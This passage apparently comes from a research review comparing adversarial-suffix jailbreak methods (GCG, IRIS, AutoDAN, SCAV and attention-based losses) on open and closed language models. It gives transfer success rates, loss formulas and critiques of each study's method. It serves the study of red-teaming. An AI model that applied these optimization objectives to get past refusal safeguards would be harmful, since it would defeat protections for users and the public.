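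On Llama-3, plain GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and IRIS on 58%, with each suffix tested on the request it was optimized for. The combined loss still reached 50% with the stock "Sure, here is" opening as the target, so the refusal term seems to account for most of the gain. Ben-Tov and Sharif found the opposite when they tried the same combination on Gemma-3-12B-it and scored it on held-out requests.

 

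Other teams' success rates for plain GCG on Llama-3-8B range from 10% to 59%, so 2% is an unusually low baseline. Huang, Shah and colleagues also seem to have tuned $\beta$ on the same 50 requests they used to measure the 58%.

For closed models, they did separate the requests, choosing one suffix per attack on the 50 training requests and scoring it on 50 others, with Llama Guard 2 as judge. All the suffixes came from Llama-3. SCAV uses a classifier trained on activations to guide AutoDAN, which starts from hand-written text.

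| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| IRIS with GCG | 86% | 30% | 22% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% | 60% |
| SCAV | 72% | 54% | 60% | 70% |
| IRIS with AutoDAN | 90% | 52% | 76% | 86% |

The IRIS loss raised the transfer score on all four models with both optimizers, by 34 points on average with GCG and by about 26 with AutoDAN. This is the best evidence that an internal term can help a suffix transfer. But the optimizer and the starting text matter at least as much on the newer models. Switching from GCG to AutoDAN without an internal term raised the score on GPT-4o from 2% to 56%, while adding the IRIS loss to GCG raised it only to 22%. The gain from IRIS also may not come from activations alone, because IRIS changes the target string too, and none of these runs uses the new target without the refusal term.

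The formula for choosing the suffix doesn't specify which model's replies were used. If they came from the closed model, each attack needed 2,500 replies from it (50 suffixes on 50 requests) before the test began, so the result is not purely transfer.

The scores fell on requests from a different dataset. With the same judge, IRIS with AutoDAN dropped from 76% on AdvBench to 44% on HarmBench for GPT-4o, from 52% to 32% for GPT-4, and from 90% to 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. On o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, IRIS led SCAV only when one suffix was allowed. The best single suffix scored 66% for IRIS and 40% for SCAV, but when an attack counted as successful if any of 50 suffixes worked, IRIS scored 78% and SCAV 80%.

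### Similar transfer without activations

Yang and colleagues improved transfer with a method that uses only output probabilities. They attribute poor transfer to two problems with GCG's target string: the model would not choose that opening itself, and the loss puts too much weight on the later tokens. They therefore add an instruction to the prompt telling the model how to begin, and compute the loss on only the first two target tokens. They also put the optimized text before the request, because a suffix needed more than two tokens in the loss to work well.

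They optimized 100 tokens on 20 HarmBench requests for 500 steps, repeated each search three times, and tested the resulting prompts on HarmBench's standard 200 requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the success rate rose from 31.5% to 85.2%, and the standard deviation between runs fell from 27.6 points to 0.3. If the 20 training requests are among the 200, they can account for at most 10 points of any score.

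The next table sets these results beside those for IRIS with GCG. Both searches ran on Llama-3-8B.

| Tested on | GCG, Huang, Shah and colleagues | IRIS with GCG | GCG, Yang and colleagues | Method of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (source) | 2% | 58% | 32% | 85% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12% | 82% | 18% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 8% | 2% | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 47% | 72% |
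| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 6% | 14% |

The columns aren't strictly comparable because the judges and requests differ, and the IRIS figures for the three open models come from an easier test, in which suffixes were tried on the requests they were optimized for. The output-only method does better on the open models and the internal one does better on the closed models, but the differences in set-up could explain either lead. Yang and colleagues' method also raised transfer to Qwen2-7B, another weakly defended model, to about 88%.

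Most of their gain comes from the instruction in the prompt, not the shorter loss. Averaged over the seven target models, transfer from Llama-3 was 18.4% for GCG, 14.1% with only the shorter loss, 44.8% with only the instruction, and 50.3% with both. The shorter loss helped mainly on the best-defended targets, such as Llama-2, where it raised transfer from 4.7% to 21%. When the search ran on Llama-2 instead, the shorter loss made almost no difference (49.3% against 49.9%).

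The tables lack the control that Ben-Tov and Sharif used for their hand-written layout, a run with the instruction and an unoptimized string. Without it, we can't tell how much of the transfer comes from the search, because an instruction in plain English should work on many models.

The same prompts gave very different results on other datasets. On GPT-3.5 Turbo they scored 72% on HarmBench, 85% on 320 AIR-Bench requests based on regulations and company policies, and 11% on WildAttack's 217 requests from real attacks. A universality score therefore needs to be reported with the name of its test set.

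### Universal suffixes and attention

The direction-based losses are based on the assumption that universal suffixes share an internal effect. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) tested a related idea in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They tried 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimized for a single request, on 741 requests, with the small StrongREJECT model as judge. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. This agrees with the finding of Huang, Shah and colleagues that universality often appears without any effort to produce it.

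One experiment tested how the suffixes work by blocking attention from the suffix to one group of later tokens at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens made nearly every successful attack fail, while blocking it to other groups did so only occasionally. In the reverse experiment, copying the attention outputs at the template tokens from a successful prompt into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

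They measure the suffix's share of this influence with a dominance score. At the last template token, a layer's attention output $Y$ is the sum of contributions $Y_i$ from the earlier tokens, and

$$D_{\text{suffix}} = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} Y_i\big) \cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

The scores of all tokens sum to 1. If the request contributes (1, 1) and the suffix (3, −1), then $Y = (4, 0)$. The request scores 4/16 = 0.25 and the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other kinds of added text, including hand-written jailbreaks.

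The score at layer 20, averaged over requests, had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality across 350 suffixes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer gave 0.62. The relationship also held among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a side effect of the attacks succeeding. But it is moderate, since a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then added a term that rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix:

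$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell,\,h} \sum_{i \in \text{suffix}} \sum_{j \in \text{template}} A^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i},$$

where $A^{(\ell,h)}_{j,i}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$ when processing token $j$. (The printed formula adds the term instead of subtracting it, which would discourage attention to the suffix in a loss that the search minimizes.) The sum covers the middle 80% of the layers, unlike the term of Wang and colleagues, which uses only the last layer and the target tokens.

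Their test follows most of the rules above. They optimized a suffix for each of ten requests with three seeds, chose $\alpha$ on a separate set, and scored the suffixes on requests they had not used in either step.

| Model | Average universality, GCG | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

The term improved universality on all three models, though the gain on Qwen is about the size of the reported uncertainty. Searching on one request takes a tenth of the computation of searching on ten, so the term is a way to get a reusable suffix with less computation. Starting from a hand-written jailbreak prompt and leaving GCG's loss unchanged gave mostly similar gains. In a later test on Gemma-3-12B-it, Ben-Tov and Sharif found no consistent benefit from this kind of term.

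### Where transfer fails

These attention results don't cover transfer to a second model, for which the evidence is worse. Meade and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes on several groups of models, three suffixes per group, and tried them on 13 open models. They scored the suffixes on the requests used in the search, which should inflate the results. Even so, suffixes optimized on the groups that Zou and colleagues had recommended for transfer gave zero average gain over plain requests on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Starling-7B-β. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B did not work on Llama-2-13B, or the other way round, so even models from one family may not share a weakness. The suffixes transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo but hardly to GPT-4.

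Some of these failures come from the search itself. Suffixes optimized on Llama-2-13B added only four points on that model on average, so they can't be expected to work on other models. A stronger objective might do better, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that it does, to a limited extent.

The same study shows why universality and transfer need separate tests. The models that resisted had learned from people's preferences between replies, through reinforcement learning or a similar method. Models that had only imitated examples of good replies were much easier to break, and most suffixes optimized on them also worked on new requests from five safety datasets, one of them AdvBench itself. These suffixes were universal on their own model and still unreliable on others. (The paper's title uses "universal" for transfer between models. The published version, *Investigating Adversarial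 Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, has a new title and calls the transfer "poor and inconsistent".)

In the later studies, too, prompts transfer mostly to weaker models. Prompts optimized on Llama-3 worked on 82% to 88% of requests to Vicuna but only 8% to 21% of requests to Llama-2, both for IRIS with GCG and for the method of Yang and colleagues. The prompts that Yang and colleagues optimized on Llama-2 worked on only 5% of requests to Llama-3.

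Only one small test of this kind has used a purely internal objective. Akar optimized a single suffix to reproduce the effect of the reversed refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B on 22 harmful requests. The HarmBench classifier labeled answers harmful for 10 of the 22 training requests, 7 of 22 new ones, and 2 of the 22 training requests on Gemma-1.1-2B, an older model of similar size. The suffix lost some of its effect on new requests and most of it on the other model, as one would expect if the objective is tied to one model's activations. The samples are too small for a firm conclusion, and Akar's test did not include an output objective for comparison.

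Not every 2026 paper that claims strong transfer reports a transfer rate. *TAO-Attack* (2026) applied one universal suffix unchanged to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo and presented selected examples in which it worked. These examples show that the suffix can transfer, but not how often it does. Both models were already old when the paper appeared.

The newest closed models in these tests date from about early 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that companies run in late 2026. Closed services can also filter prompts before the model processes them. When Huang, Shah and colleagues sent 2,500 IRIS prompts to OpenAI's o1-mini, the filter stopped 1,023, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. The transfer rate was 22% across all the prompts, but 36% among those that reached the model. A tester who wants to know whether an objective finds weaknesses that models share needs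 the second rate, which few services make it possible to compute.
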